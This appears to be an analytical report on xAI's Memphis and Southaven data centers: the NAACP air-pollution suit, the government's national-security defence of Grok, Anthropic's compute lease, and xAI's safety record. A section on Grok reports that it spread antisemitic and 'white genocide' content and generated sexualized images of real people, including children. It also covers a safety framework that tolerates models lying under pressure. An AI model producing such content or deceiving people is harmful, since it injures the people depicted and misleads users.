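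The motion also had a technical problem because the department had filed it in the name of the United States, while the Act gives the right to intervene to the EPA's administrator. In July the department told the court that the administrator, Lee Zeldin, also supported the motion, which corrected "an apparent mistake", according to the Society of Environmental Journalists' *EPA Joins DOJ’s Legal Defense of Musk’s xAI*.

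### What the Pentagon said about Grok

The motion included a sworn declaration by Cameron Stanley, the Defense Department's chief digital and artificial intelligence officer. Stanley called Grok's continued operation "a matter of paramount national security". He considered four proprietary models fit for national security work and said only three of them, including Grok, were suitable for critical missions on both Secret and Top Secret networks. The military uses a version called the Grok Gov Model, which he said had features that no other frontier model offers.

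Stanley's main example was Operation Epic Fury, the recent attacks on Iran. He wrote that Grok, working through the Pentagon's Maven system, enabled American forces to fire more than 2,000 munitions at 2,000 separate targets in 96 hours. He warned that the NAACP's request would cause a shortage of energy or spare computing power, which could severely affect many of the department's tools.

Governor Tate Reeves also supported the motion on economic grounds. In a letter, he said that a shutdown would disrupt the state's economy and that xAI's investment would create thousands of jobs, according to Route Fifty's *Department of Justice sides with Elon Musk’s xAI in Southaven lawsuit* (2026). Southaven's mayor had predicted more than 100 jobs, though the governor may have been counting construction work.

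xAI went further in October, when it supported the government in the federal appeals court. "The American military relies on Grok for targeting operations in an ongoing military conflict", the company wrote on October 12, according to Bot Mutiny's *xAI Tells Court Military Uses Grok for Targeting* (2026). The brief did not name the conflict.

### The appeal and the October rulings

In August, Brown told the parties by telephone that she intended to deny the request for dismissal. On September 18, without waiting for her written order, the government appealed to the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Mississippi, Louisiana and Texas, arguing that her failure to rule amounted to a denial. It also asked the court to pause the NAACP's case, the request that xAI's brief supported. The Fifth Circuit refused to pause the case, but it has not decided whether the government can end a citizen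 suit.

On October 19, Brown allowed the government to join the case but held that it had no power to dismiss the suit. She wrote that Congress meant citizens to be able to sue when regulators decline to enforce the law, and that the government can prevent such a suit only by diligently pursuing its own civil action. She also considered an amendment that Congress rejected in 1990, which would have let the EPA's administrator take over a citizen's claims for penalties and end them. The rejection could have supported either side, since Congress might have opposed giving the administrator that power or thought the amendment unnecessary. Brown gave this history little weight, saying that at most it showed that some members in 1990 believed the administrator had no such power.

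She called the appeal premature and the national security rationale irrelevant to the motion, according to *Trump administration sues NAACP to kill pollution case against xAI* (Moltzen, 2026). The government came close to conceding the second point in its own memorandum, which said that its reasons for opposing the suit "do not dictate whether this Court should dismiss" the case, because courts should not review them.

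Four days later the government filed a complaint against the NAACP within the same lawsuit. It asked Brown to declare that the right to intervene includes a right to dismiss, and that the suit "cannot proceed against the objection of the United States", as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *U.S. Moves to Block NAACP Suit Over xAI Grok Turbines* (2026). It also asked for its legal costs. Brown had given the government until that day to file a pleading if it wanted to take part, and most of the filing repeated the argument she had just rejected. Moltzen's headline is accurate but makes the filing sound like a new attack.

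Her October 30 ruling makes that argument even harder to defend. She held that citizen plaintiffs do not use executive power, which implies that they take none from the president when he objects to their suit.

The Fifth Circuit may be more receptive to the government's argument. In a 2024 case against ExxonMobil, eight of its judges joined a dissent warning that citizen suits could usurp the executive branch's role as prosecutor. Seven judges answered that the suit raised no such problem, partly because the government supported it. That reason does not apply in Mississippi, where the government opposes the suit. Beveridge & Diamond's *DOJ Argues for Executive Control Over Citizen Suits* notes that Justices Thomas, Kavanaugh and Barrett raised related questions in a 2023 fraud case.

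### Does the national security argument hold up?

The government has good evidence that the military uses Grok and values it, but it has shown much less about the turbines. In the passages it quotes, Stanley doesn't say how much of Colossus 2 serves the military, or which tools would stop if xAI lost a given number of megawatts. The military struck 2,000 targets quickly with Grok's help, but there is no figure for how quickly it would have done so without Grok.

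xAI's own business also counts against the argument. The company rents all of Colossus 1 and part of Colossus 2 to others, including Anthropic, whose access an injunction could put at risk. If power were short, xAI could presumably serve the Pentagon first and its tenants afterwards. Classified work may need special hardware that other capacity can't replace, but the government would have to show that.

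A court could stop short of shutting down every turbine by giving xAI time to install pollution controls, letting the cleaner turbines run, or exempting any capacity the military needs. Mississippi's timetable already requires every temporary turbine to stop by July 2027, though xAI expects to have its permanent plant by then.

A better version of the argument is that the government shouldn't depend on too few competing suppliers. A presidential memorandum of June 5 criticized earlier administrations for "dangerous dependencies on single vendors", and if only three models can do the most sensitive work, losing one matters. A model that can't be trained on new hardware will also fall behind within months. These concerns are reasonable, and Brown may have to consider them, because judges must weigh the public interest before granting an injunction. Her remark that national security was irrelevant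 applied only to the motion to dismiss. In *Winter* (2008) the Supreme Court lifted restrictions on Navy sonar that were meant to protect whales, largely because the Navy needed realistic training.

The argument would excuse too much, because the same reasoning would cover a data center's water, buildings and noise as well as its gas turbines. Stanley's declaration also describes three other models as fit for national security work, so their developers could make the same claim. The exemption would grow as a model became more useful to the military, and the most capable developers would be the hardest to hold to ordinary rules.

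The Justice Department's legal theory is broader still, because it doesn't depend on national security. If the government can end a citizen suit without a court reviewing its reasons, it can end one against a paper mill with no military customers. The department noted that the Clean Water Act, the Endangered Species Act and the main federal laws on hazardous waste have similar provisions. E&E News' *DOJ hits citizen enforcement as it retreats from pollution cases* predicted that a win for the department would also affect antitrust and civil rights laws. That probably goes too far, since the department says in its memorandum that private suits under those laws generally raise no Article II problem because they compensate plaintiffs for their own losses.

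That distinction matters to anyone who hopes to restrain a frontier developer through the courts. Suits for compensation, such as the Southaven residents' class action over noise and property values, would survive even if the government won completely. But suits to enforce a public rule before anyone can prove an injury could proceed only if the president tolerated them. Suits to enforce rules about testing dangerous models would mostly be of this second kind, since those rules are meant to prevent harm that has not happened yet.

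So far the courts have applied ordinary air pollution law to xAI despite objections from the state, the Justice Department and the Pentagon, but not fast enough to affect construction. Between the NAACP's notice in February and the middle of July, xAI increased its temporary turbines from 27 to 69. If the case lasts beyond July 2027, there may be no temporary turbines left to stop, which would leave penalties as the only remedy.

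## Anthropic's lease of the Colossus data centers

On May 6, 2026, the day the NAACP asked a federal court to stop the unpermitted turbines at Southaven, Anthropic announced that it would rent all the computing capacity at Colossus 1. Anthropic makes the Claude models, which compete with xAI's Grok. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic with safety as a stated purpose, and many AI safety advocates regard it as the most careful frontier developer.

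### What Anthropic is renting

The first deal gave Anthropic access within a month to more than 300 megawatts of capacity, with over 220,000 Nvidia chips, according to Anthropic's *Higher usage limits for Claude and a compute deal with SpaceX*. Anthropic was short of computing power, and on the same day it doubled some usage limits for paying customers.

Earlier in the year, Musk had called Anthropic's AI "misanthropic and evil". Morningstar's *Anthropic strikes SpaceX deal to fuel Claude Code growth* reports that after meeting the company's team, he wrote that "no one set off my evil detector" and that he was willing to lease Colossus 1 because xAI had already moved its training to Colossus 2. He may also have had a more practical reason. *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that xAI had struggled to use the site for Grok because of delays in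 connecting it to xAI's other campuses, an aging network and a mix of chip generations.

The contracts are for cloud services, though Musk called the arrangement a lease. SpaceX keeps the buildings, chips and turbines, and Anthropic pays to use the computers. Anthropic therefore doesn't hold the air permits, and the NAACP did not sue it.

Later in May, Anthropic expanded the deal to Colossus 2, as its co-founder and chief compute officer, Tom Brown, announced on X. The company planned to add chips there throughout June, mainly to run Claude for subscribers, according to The Deep Dive's *SpaceX S-1 Reveals Anthropic Is Paying $1.25 Billion a Month*.

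The price became public on May 20 in SpaceX's filing for its stock market listing, and Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026) added up the payments. Both companies have since described larger or longer commitments. According to the Chinese news report *Anthropic与SpaceX签署最高845亿美元算力协议，可提前90天发通知解除* (凤凰网, 2026), a draft of Anthropic's prospectus that Reuters saw in September put the maximum at $84.5 billion. The public version in October raised it to $120.5 billion. The financial newsletter *Anthropic and SpaceX* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) compared the two companies' filings and found that the earliest exit date had also changed.

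| Date (2026) | Source of the terms | Maximum payment | When either side can leave |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 6 | Anthropic's announcement | Not disclosed | Not disclosed |
| May 20 | SpaceX's first public filing | $1.25 billion a month to May 2029, nearly $45 billion in all | On 90 days' notice |
| June 12 | SpaceX's final prospectus | The same monthly rate | On 90 days' notice, after the first three months |
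| September | Anthropic's draft prospectus | $84.5 billion | On 90 days' notice |
| October 26 | Anthropic's public prospectus | $120.5 billion, at about $3.1 billion a month from December | On 90 days' notice, after fixed periods ending in January and March 2027 |

Under the October terms, neither company can leave the first agreement before about April 2027, or the second before about the end of May, so Anthropic can no longer leave within 90 days.

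### Which power Anthropic's share uses

Colossus 1 runs on grid power and the 15 turbines that have a county permit and catalytic controls. xAI does not publish how much electricity each source supplies. The site's substations could carry nearly enough power for everything Anthropic rents there, but the Memphis utility supplies less than 160 megawatts to xAI's two Memphis campuses combined. If Colossus 1 is running at full capacity, the turbines must be generating nearly half of its power or more.

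Colossus 2 gets its power mainly from the Southaven plant, including the temporary turbines in the NAACP's lawsuit. SpaceX's June prospectus covered about 325,000 chips in total. Subtracting the 220,000 at Colossus 1 leaves up to 105,000 for Colossus 2.

A rough calculation shows why the smaller share matters more for air pollution. Colossus 1 needs about 1.4 kilowatts per chip, so 105,000 chips would use about 143 megawatts at the same rate. Qiang and colleagues' figures for the Southaven turbines average 0.81 pounds of nitrogen oxides per megawatt-hour, so generating 143 megawatts all year would emit about 500 tons, nearly six times what the county permit allows from all the turbines at Colossus 1. The true figure could be higher, because newer chips tend to use more power, or lower, if some of the electricity for Colossus 2 comes from the grid.

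Anthropic is probably using much more capacity than it was in June. It had already rented all of Colossus 1, so the extra capacity in the October terms must be somewhere else. At June's average price per chip, Colossus 1 would account for about $850 million of the $3.1 billion a month, leaving nearly three-quarters for other sites. The most likely site is Colossus 2, where Epoch AI lists Anthropic as a user, but the published terms don't give a location for the added chips.

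Someone who defends the lease by pointing to the permit at Colossus 1 is therefore defending what is probably the smaller part of it.

### What Anthropic has said about Memphis

Anthropic's announcement does not mention the turbines, air pollution or the people who live near the data centers. Brown's post was about capacity. The Deep Dive reported that a spokesperson confirmed the monthly price to Business Insider. If Anthropic has met with residents or their lawyers, neither side seems to have publicized it.

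The promise in the announcement that comes closest to addressing the dispute is Anthropic's commitment to cover any increase in consumer electricity prices that its US data centers cause. It isn't clear whether that includes data centers it rents from SpaceX. Even if it does, a data center that burns gas to generate its own power may add little to its neighbors' bills, so Anthropic could keep its promise without any change to air quality in Southaven.

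In the announcement, Anthropic also describes how it chooses locations abroad. It says it is "very intentional about where we'll add capacity" and looks for democratic countries with supportive laws and secure supply chains. It also says it is exploring ways to work with local leaders and invest in the communities that host its facilities. The passage does not list pollution as a criterion or include any commitment to Memphis.

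Anthropic's infrastructure policy page describes an effort to "broaden our energy mix with geothermal, wind, solar, and emerging technologies". As of November 2026, Better Data Center Project's *How AI is powered* (2026) had found no direct commitments by the company to renewable power in the United States. Anthropic has taken over orders for gas generators worth $3.4 billion (Stan, 2026, *Anthropic buys $3.4bn of gas generators, FT reports*). *The Climate Question Hanging Over Anthropic’s IPO* (Worland, 2026) noted that the company rarely discusses the climate effects of its expansion.

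A tenant may have ordinary reasons to say nothing about its landlord's lawsuit, such as legal advice or a contract that forbids comment. But neither would stop Anthropic from publishing its own standard for the power it buys, such as a rule that every generator serving it must have an air permit.

### Who objected and who defended the deal

Environmental criticism came quickly. On the day the deal was announced, Wittenberg (2026) reported it in *Anthropic moves into Musk’s Memphis data center*, along with the site's history of unpermitted turbines and xAI's unfinished water plant.

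A week later, on May 13, the climate writer Ketan Joshi published the most detailed attack on the lease. *Why Anthropic's ultra-dirty deal shouldn't surprise you at all* (Joshi, 2026) argued that the lease was consistent with Anthropic's record. In a July 2025 paper, the company had urged the US government to set targets for new gas-fired generation, though it also supported solar and nuclear power. Joshi also complained that Anthropic, unlike Google, Microsoft and Meta, publishes no formal figures on its energy use or emissions. By his account, the Colossus announcement was the company's first meaningful disclosure of where Claude runs and how much power it needs.

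Joshi aimed much of this at Claude's customers. Earlier in the year, a campaign called QuitGPT had urged people to leave OpenAI over its work for the military, and its promoters, including the historian Rutger Bregman, often recommended Claude instead. Joshi told Claude subscribers they could be confident that a notorious polluter was now producing their output. That goes too far, because Anthropic also runs Claude on Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's computers. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) describes software that distributes the work among them, and subscribers cannot know which data center processed a question.

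On May 18 the blogger McFoxo (2026), in *Claude prompts will soon directly poison lungs in South Memphis*, blamed the deal on Anthropic's ideology, labeling it TESCREAL, a critics' acronym for a group of movements that includes effective altruism and longtermism. McFoxo also claimed that xAI had caused a "clinically significant" loss of air quality in South Memphis. No published study establishes that, and most of the turbines that had run at Colossus 1 were gone before Anthropic arrived.

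McFoxo's post also describes Claude users on the social network Bluesky who had condemned Colossus when only Grok ran there, but who now said that air pollution was complicated and questioned the "breathless reporting". The account is hostile and names nobody. If it is accurate, these users had a reasonable point about Colossus 1, but their timing was suspicious.

Local opponents' responses to the lease are less prominent than their views of xAI. Abre' Conner, the NAACP's head of environmental and climate justice, told Scientific American that the group hoped to deter the rest of the industry from copying xAI. She was explaining the lawsuit, but her remark applies equally well to a company that leases the data centers.

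AI safety organizations have been even less visible. None seems to have publicly endorsed the lease, opposed it, or asked Anthropic to attach conditions, though some advocates may have raised it privately with people they know at the company.

### Does it matter that the turbines came first?

The best defense of Anthropic is that xAI built both sites before Anthropic became a customer. By May 2026, the dispute over Colossus 1 was almost two years old, and the site's turbines without pollution controls were gone. If Anthropic had declined, SpaceX could have rented the computers to someone else. SpaceX told the Securities and Exchange Commission on June 1 that the capacity "would easily be redeployed to other customers" or used for its own models, Cape Fear Advisors reported. On this view, refusing the deal would have weakened Anthropic without making the air cleaner.

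The rest of the defense is based on Anthropic's safety mission. If the most careful developer falls behind, less careful ones will build the most capable models and have more influence over how the industry and governments handle them. In its prospectus, quoted by Forlini, Anthropic says that its ability to develop frontier models "depends on our access to enormous and increasing quantities of specialized compute". Someone who thinks advanced AI could kill billions of people, and that Anthropic's presence at the frontier makes this less likely, will find it hard to give up that presence because of a few hundred tons of nitrogen oxide emissions.

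Critics reply that the rent finances the data centers' operator, SpaceX, which is still expanding in Southaven. SpaceX's largest customer, which Bloomberg has identified as Anthropic, supplied $5.03 billion, or 34.5%, of its revenue in the third quarter of 2026.

The claim that the turbines came first is also only partly true. According to the state's list, xAI added 11 temporary turbines at Southaven, with 315 megawatts of capacity and no catalytic controls, between May 12 and July 15, while Anthropic was moving into Colossus 2. xAI may well have ordered them before it signed with Anthropic, so the dates don't show that the lease caused the expansion. But Anthropic was not only taking over existing equipment, and it agreed to the larger October commitment after the whole fleet was public knowledge.

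Another customer would not necessarily have appeared, either. SpaceX had a reason to tell regulators that it could easily replace Anthropic, because it was arguing that it did not depend on the contract and so did not have to publish it. In its listing documents, it described the deal as a way to "monetize unused compute capacity". If xAI had trouble using Colossus 1, some of those computers might have stood idle for a while, and the permitted turbines might have run less. But the shortage of AI computing power makes it unlikely that the computers would have stayed idle for long.

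The mission argument could justify buying the computing power, but it doesn't explain why Anthropic couldn't ask for cleaner electricity as part of the deal, for example by insisting on catalysts on the turbines. Most of the initial capacity was for serving paying customers, which supports safety work only indirectly, through revenue.

### What a large customer could demand

Anthropic could have asked for several things that local opponents want: an air permit for every turbine that serves it, catalytic controls on all of them, and public hourly data on running time and emissions. A less demanding request would have been for xAI to run the 14 cleaner turbines at Southaven as much as possible before starting the others.

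Some of these demands look small compared with the rent. Scientific American calculated that the $100 million needed to finish the Memphis water plant was less than three days of Anthropic's payments. It is about one day of payments at the December rate.

Anthropic's bargaining power is uncertain, because losing the computers would hurt it, just as losing a third of its revenue would hurt SpaceX. *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) reports that Anthropic spent $5.0 billion on short-term computing capacity in the third quarter, about half of its compute and infrastructure bill. Anthropic doesn't name the supplier, but the amount is nearly identical to what SpaceX received from its largest customer. Anthropic paid significantly more for this capacity than for comparable long-term capacity, which suggests that it had few alternatives.

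Either company can end the lease. Musk wrote in May that the short term "was our request, not Anthropic's". If Anthropic repeatedly pressed SpaceX about air permits, SpaceX might give notice before Anthropic did.

Anthropic's bargaining position should improve during 2027 as other suppliers deliver. *SpaceX, Adding It Up*, by Cape Fear Advisors, reports that the chipmaker AMD has agreed to provide up to two gigawatts, with the first due in the first half of the year. By then, a threat to leave would have little effect on the temporary turbines, since most of them must stop between March and July anyway. It could still affect how xAI runs the 41 permanent turbines and what it builds next.

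Anthropic had its best opportunities to bargain earlier, when it was deciding whether to sign in May and whether to spend more in the following months. A customer can bargain without threatening to leave by offering a bigger contract in return for better equipment, and Anthropic was offering a much bigger contract.

There is no public evidence that Anthropic used this opportunity. SpaceX argued that it did not have to file the agreements, so their full text isn't public, and they could contain environmental terms that neither company has mentioned. But if Anthropic asked for catalytic controls in May, it did not get them on the turbines that arrived that summer. It would also be odd for a company facing this much criticism to keep a concession on pollution secret.

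The county permit for Colossus 1 expires on January 2, 2027, the same month the first fixed period of the lease ends. Anthropic could also take that opportunity to tell xAI and the county that it wants the turbines to keep their present limits, or that it would rather use the grid. Either request would be simpler than asking xAI to refit the Southaven plant, and Anthropic could make it publicly.

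### How the lease changes the alliance question

Before May 2026, a safety advocate who joined the campaign against the turbines would have been opposing only xAI. Many advocates already distrusted the company, so joining would have lost them few friends. From that month on, a court order cutting power to Colossus 2 could also reduce Anthropic's computing capacity.

How advocates should respond depends on what they think of Anthropic. Those who believe that a careful developer must stay at the frontier now have a reason to keep out of the dispute, or to hope that the NAACP wins penalties instead of an injunction. Those who want every frontier developer to slow down have the opposite incentive, because a single injunction could now restrain both xAI and Anthropic. Advocates who work at Anthropic or hope to influence it from outside would risk their relationship with the company by campaigning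 against its supplier.

The lease gives local opponents a second company to pressure, and probably a more responsive one. Anthropic's customers care about its reputation, as the QuitGPT campaign showed, and it has publicly promised to consider the communities around its data centers. Safety advocates could help here in a way they could not with Musk, because Anthropic has more reason to listen to them. They could ask it to publish a power standard without asking it to give up any chips.

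The critics' rhetoric makes it harder for safety advocates and local opponents to cooperate. McFoxo attributes the deal to the ideas behind much of AI safety, and Joshi links the promotion of Claude to effective altruism, a movement that has funded much of the field. A resident who accepts their account would see safety advocates as Anthropic's allies. The advocates could most easily disprove this by asking Anthropic the questions about permits and emissions that the NAACP has been asking xAI.

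## Whether xAI's conduct is typical of frontier developers

A company that ran turbines without permits might be just as casual about its promises on AI safety, and other developers might power their data centers the way xAI does. Either would give AI safety advocates more reason to care about Memphis, but the turbine dispute alone doesn't show that either is true.

### xAI's promises about its models

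In May 2024, around the time the first turbines reached Colossus 1, xAI and 15 other companies signed the UK and South Korean governments' voluntary *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). Each company promised to publish a safety framework, a document on how it would handle severe risks from its models, before a summit in France in February 2025.

xAI had published only a draft by then. Many others also fell short. The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog group, found that most of the signers, including Meta and Mistral, had failed to keep every part of the promise. xAI's final framework came out in August 2025, six months late. In METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), the nonprofit evaluation group counted xAI among twelve developers that had published such policies by December, although 20 companies had signed the commitments.

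In July 2025 xAI released Grok 4 without a system card, the safety-testing report that developers customarily publish with a major model (Nolan, *Elon Musk released xAI’s Grok 4 without any safety reports*, 2025). Safety researchers at two competitors publicly objected. Samuel Marks of Anthropic called the launch "reckless", according to Futurism's *Ring The Alarm*. Boaz Barak of OpenAI noted that even the Chinese company DeepSeek publishes such reports, and complained that Grok's "companion mode" worsened emotional dependence on chatbots.

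Both men worked for xAI's rivals, and the rest of the industry also had an uneven record. OpenAI had published no system card for GPT-4.1, which it said was not a frontier model, and Google had released its report on Gemini 2.5 Pro only after releasing the model. Dan Hendrycks, who advised xAI on safety, replied that the company had tested Grok 4 for dangerous capabilities. Outsiders could not see any results until August, about six weeks after the launch, when xAI published its first system card. It also published system cards with its next two major releases, Grok 4 Fast and Grok 4.1.

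The content of the framework also drew criticism. xAI's only release test for guarding against models that pursue their own aims was whether the model lied in less than half of the cases on MASK, a benchmark that measures whether a model will say things it doesn't believe under pressure. *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, a post on the blog ailabwatch, argued that MASK has almost nothing to do with catastrophic risk. Even if it did, a model that lied 49% of the time would pass. xAI said it planned to add other thresholds, but it had not replied to the criticism.

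### Grok's misconduct and xAI's grades

Grok's public behavior has caused xAI more trouble than the company's paperwork has. In May 2025 the chatbot brought up "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations. xAI blamed an unauthorized change and began publishing Grok's standing instructions, which many developers keep private. Two months later, days after Musk announced an improved version, Grok praised Hitler and repeated an antisemitic trope more than 100 times in an hour, according to a congressional letter that Senator Hickenlooper's office (2025) published. xAI apologized and blamed a faulty update to the bot, not the underlying model.

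The largest incident came that winter, when users on X used Grok to undress people in photographs. The Center for Countering Digital Hate estimated that Grok produced three million sexualized images in about ten days, including roughly 23,000 of children. X later blocked Grok from editing photographs of real people in this way. In November 2026 Virginia and Oregon sued SpaceX, alleging that the company had knowingly failed to block such images while advertising strong protections (O'Shei, *State lawsuits target missing guardrails in Grok*, 2026). New Mexico has since sued Musk personally as well as his companies, alleging that they ignored warnings from staff (MadRobot, *New Mexico sues Elon Musk himself*, 2026). A former xAI engineer says the company fired him for raising concerns about Grok's safety (Mullick, *Former xAI engineer alleges he was fired after raising Grok safety concerns*,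 2026). These are all allegations, and the state lawsuits are only weeks old.

These incidents are evidence of how well xAI checks a product before millions of people can use it, although none was the kind of catastrophe that AI safety advocates worry about most.

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on extreme risks from AI, regularly asks a panel of outside experts to grade the leading developers, and xAI's grade has fallen. *AI Safety Index Winter 2025* (2025) gave xAI a D and ranked it fourth of eight companies. *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) gave it an F and ranked it seventh of nine, behind every other American company. The change in rank exaggerates the decline, because five companies were within 0.2 points of each other in the December index. But xAI's score also fell by more than 40%, from 1.17 to 0.65 on a scale where a D is worth 1.

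The panel found "no evidence of a meaningful safety team" at xAI. It also found that nothing in the company's procedures connects a dangerous test result to the decision about whether to release a model. If that is right, xAI could fully follow its own framework and still release a model that crossed one of its thresholds.

These grades are expert opinions, and the institute is not neutral. Of its 37 indicators, one is whether a company answered the institute's survey, which xAI did not, and another is whether the company endorsed a 2025 statement on superintelligence that the institute organized. The panel also criticized the leading companies, reporting that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped promises to pause development if their models became too dangerous. xAI's framework earned a D, better than the grades of four companies in China and Europe.

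The company has shown signs of improvement since the panel stopped collecting evidence in June. When it launched Grok 4.7 in September, it announced record scores on two benchmarks that measure whether a model refuses dangerous requests about biology and hacking (Deutscher, 2026, *SpaceX launches Grok 4.7 with long-horizon processing, safety upgrades*).

| Date | Safety promises and Grok | Turbines |
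|---|---|---|
| May–June 2024 | xAI promises a safety framework by February 2025 | The first turbines arrive at Colossus 1 without a permit |
| February 2025 | The deadline passes with only a draft published | xAI runs turbines while the county considers its application |
| July 2025 | Grok posts antisemitic messages; Grok 4 comes out without a system card | The county permits 15 turbines; Mississippi tells xAI it needs no permits in Southaven |
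| August 2025 | xAI publishes its framework and first model card | The first turbines arrive in Southaven |
| January 2026 | Grok produces sexualized images of real people | The EPA restates that such turbines can need permits |
| March–July 2026 | The expert panel gives xAI an F | xAI adds 42 turbines in Southaven |
| September 2026 | Grok 4.7 launches with stronger safeguards, by the company's account | SpaceX asks Texas to authorize a gas plant before setting a start date |

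### Whether one record predicts the other

The two records have much in common. xAI put speed first in both, running turbines in Memphis for about a year before it had a permit for any of them and offering Grok 4 to the public for about six weeks before it published safety results. Its disclosures were late or incomplete, so opponents counted turbines from airplanes, and safety researchers had to rely on an adviser's statement that tests had taken place. xAI also relied on gaps in the rules. In Memphis and Southaven, it used the supposed exemption for temporary turbines. The Seoul commitments let each company choose its own thresholds, and xAI chose one that was very easy to meet.

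The two cases also differ in important ways. Unlike the Seoul commitments, the Clean Air Act is binding law, and a company that will risk breaking a federal law should find it easy to break a promise. But the turbines may be less serious than this suggests, because xAI had a regulator's written approval in Southaven, whereas nobody in authority had told it that Grok 4 needed no safety report. The engineers and environmental consultants who handled the turbines also presumably had little to do with testing Grok.

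The cost of complying also differed. Waiting for an air permit could have cost xAI many months of a data center's revenue, while publishing the results of tests it had already run would have cost almost nothing. Pressure to move fast can explain the turbines, but it does not explain the missing system card well. A small or uninfluential safety team, which is what the panel thought it saw, would explain it better.

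xAI's records on turbine permits and model safety would predict each other if both had the same cause, most obviously Musk, who runs the whole company. If he or his deputies overruled staff who wanted to wait for permits, and also overruled staff who wanted to hold back a model, then the turbines would be good evidence of what xAI will do with a more dangerous model. There is no public evidence yet that they did. New Mexico's lawsuit may produce some about model safety, since the state would have to support its claim about ignored warnings, and the NAACP's lawsuit could produce some about the turbines. For now, the two records could also be separate failures in a company that grew very quickly.

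xAI's response to enforcement may be a better guide. In Memphis, once the county was considering its application and the NAACP was threatening to sue, xAI accepted catalytic controls on 15 turbines and removed the rest. In Southaven, where the state regulator sided with it, xAI kept adding turbines during a lawsuit. Similarly, the Future of Life Institute notes that xAI and four other developers published fuller safety frameworks as legal deadlines approached in the United States and Europe. This suggests that xAI will probably obey a clear safety rule if an agency is prepared to enforce it, and will interpret a vague one in its own favor. This prediction is narrower than the claim that a company careless about air pollution will also be careless about AI, but it is more useful to anyone drafting safety laws.

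### OpenAI's gas plant in Abilene

The closest comparison with Colossus is OpenAI's Stargate campus in Abilene, Texas, which the company Crusoe is building. According to Floodlight's *Planned Texas data centers could emit more greenhouse gases than many countries* (2026), Crusoe got permission in 2024 for ten gas turbines, with a capacity of 360 megawatts, and 62 backup diesel generators. It used a type of minor permit that is more often associated with dry cleaners and auto body shops and requires no environmental study, public notice or comment period.

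Cleanview's *Stargate Abilene* dates Crusoe's application slightly later, to January 2025. Its satellite analysis shows that Crusoe finished the turbines in January 2026. By either account, Crusoe applied at least a year before finishing them, whereas xAI applied in Memphis after its turbines had been running for months.

Crusoe now wants to add 41 turbines with a capacity of 1,330 megawatts. An expansion that large needs a major permit, and the Texas regulator will hold a public meeting on the draft permit on December 21, according to Deceleration's *Abilene Longhorn Data Center Public Hearing Called for Dec. 21* (2026). The regulator announced the meeting just after resuming work on data center permits, which Governor Greg Abbott had told it to pause, as Scripps News' *Texas regulators are resuming environmental permits for data centers* (2026) reported.

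The new equipment would have the same two kinds of catalyst as the cleaner turbines at Southaven, according to the *Plain Language Summary for New Source Review (NSR) Initial Application* from TCEQ, the Texas regulator. Crusoe applied to emit about 760 tons of nitrogen oxides a year. If the plant ran all year at full capacity, that would be about 0.13 pounds per megawatt-hour, or roughly one-sixth of the Southaven fleet's average. The true difference may be smaller, because Crusoe's figure is a proposal and Southaven's is an estimate of real operation.

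The neighbors' complaints resemble those in Southaven. Omaira Garcia, an Air Force veteran whose house is about 500 yards from the power plant, told Floodlight she knew nothing of the project until well after construction began. She put the house on the market and got no offers. Her neighbor Paul Daniel, who is 81, had hoped to leave his home to his children and thinks it has lost much of its value. Crusoe replied that it takes such concerns seriously and that its investments are paying for fire trucks, school expansions and roads. It also said the first ten turbines are only for backup, although their permits allow continuous use. OpenAI did not respond.

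Bruce Buckheit, the former EPA enforcement chief who rejected xAI's 364-day exemption, also criticized the permitting at Abilene. He said that "all of this should have been rolled into one permit" and that getting a minor permit first could violate EPA policy. The NAACP likewise wants the court to treat the Southaven turbines as one power plant. However, Texas approved the minor permits, and Buckheit's view is one expert's opinion. A threatened lawsuit over a different data center, in San Antonio, may test a similar argument, according to WilmerHale's *Islanded, But Not Unregulated or Unchallenged* (2026).

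### Meta's sites in Ohio and El Paso

Meta is splitting its Ohio power supply among several gas plants. Its Prometheus data center in New Albany already has one 200-megawatt plant, with 15 turbines and 15 large piston engines. The state has approved two more plants, and its Power Siting Board held a hearing on October 6 on a fourth, of 500 megawatts. Becker (2026), an opponent who was urging readers to attend the hearing, gives these details in *Tell the Ohio Power Siting Board*.

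Judging by Becker's figures, the fourth plant would be fairly clean for its size. It could emit about 243 tons of nitrogen oxides a year, just below the usual 250-ton threshold for a major source. A plant of that capacity would emit about 1,770 tons if it ran all year at the Southaven fleet's average emission rate, so Meta's supplier must be planning effective controls or short running hours. Short hours are unlikely, because the plant is projected to emit nearly 3.5 million tons of greenhouse gases a year. Residents could object to this plant before it was built, a chance nobody in South Memphis had.

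In El Paso, Texas, the local utility wants to build a 366-megawatt gas plant for a $10 billion Meta data center. Pskowski (2026) reported in *Texas Electric Utility Only Considered Gas* that the utility considered no other source of power. In September, administrative judges recommended approval on the condition that other customers not bear the cost. The debate in El Paso is about who pays and what fuel to burn, and the plant was still waiting for approval.

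El Paso also has a border problem like Southaven's. New Mexico has greenhouse gas targets in state law and can regulate air quality and noise, but it has no power over a data center a few hundred yards over the border in Texas. *New Mexico and El Paso Spent Millions on Climate Plans* (Mendoza-Moyers and Ratje, 2026) found that neither government's plan accounted for three large data centers under construction near the state line.

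### How developers stay below the thresholds

xAI's habit of relying on gaps in the rules looks common. Floodlight identified 38 Texas data centers that had received minor permits for on-site power since 2024. More than half had estimated nitrogen oxide emissions just below a level that would have required public comment and a fuller review. One estimated 249.1 tons a year, against a threshold of 250.

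Location can serve the same purpose. Better Data Center Project's *Where is “Bring Your Own Power” being built?* (2026) maps four gas projects outside the Dallas-Fort Worth smog zone but within five miles of it. Permits are easier to get outside the zone. Developers may have chosen those sites to avoid the stricter rules, but land near a large city is also attractive for other reasons.

SpaceX now appears to be copying the rest of the industry. On September 8 it asked Texas to authorize 35 temporary turbines near the Port of Brownsville, with a capacity of about 748 megawatts, and eight permanent ones to replace them, according to The 956 Report's *35 Gas Turbines, One Data-Processing Code* (2026). The company applied for a standard permit, a streamlined permit with terms the state has already written, and paid a $900 fee. It capped nitrogen oxide emissions 1.14 tons below a federal threshold.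 SpaceX hasn't said what the plant will power, but it gave the site an industry code for data processing.

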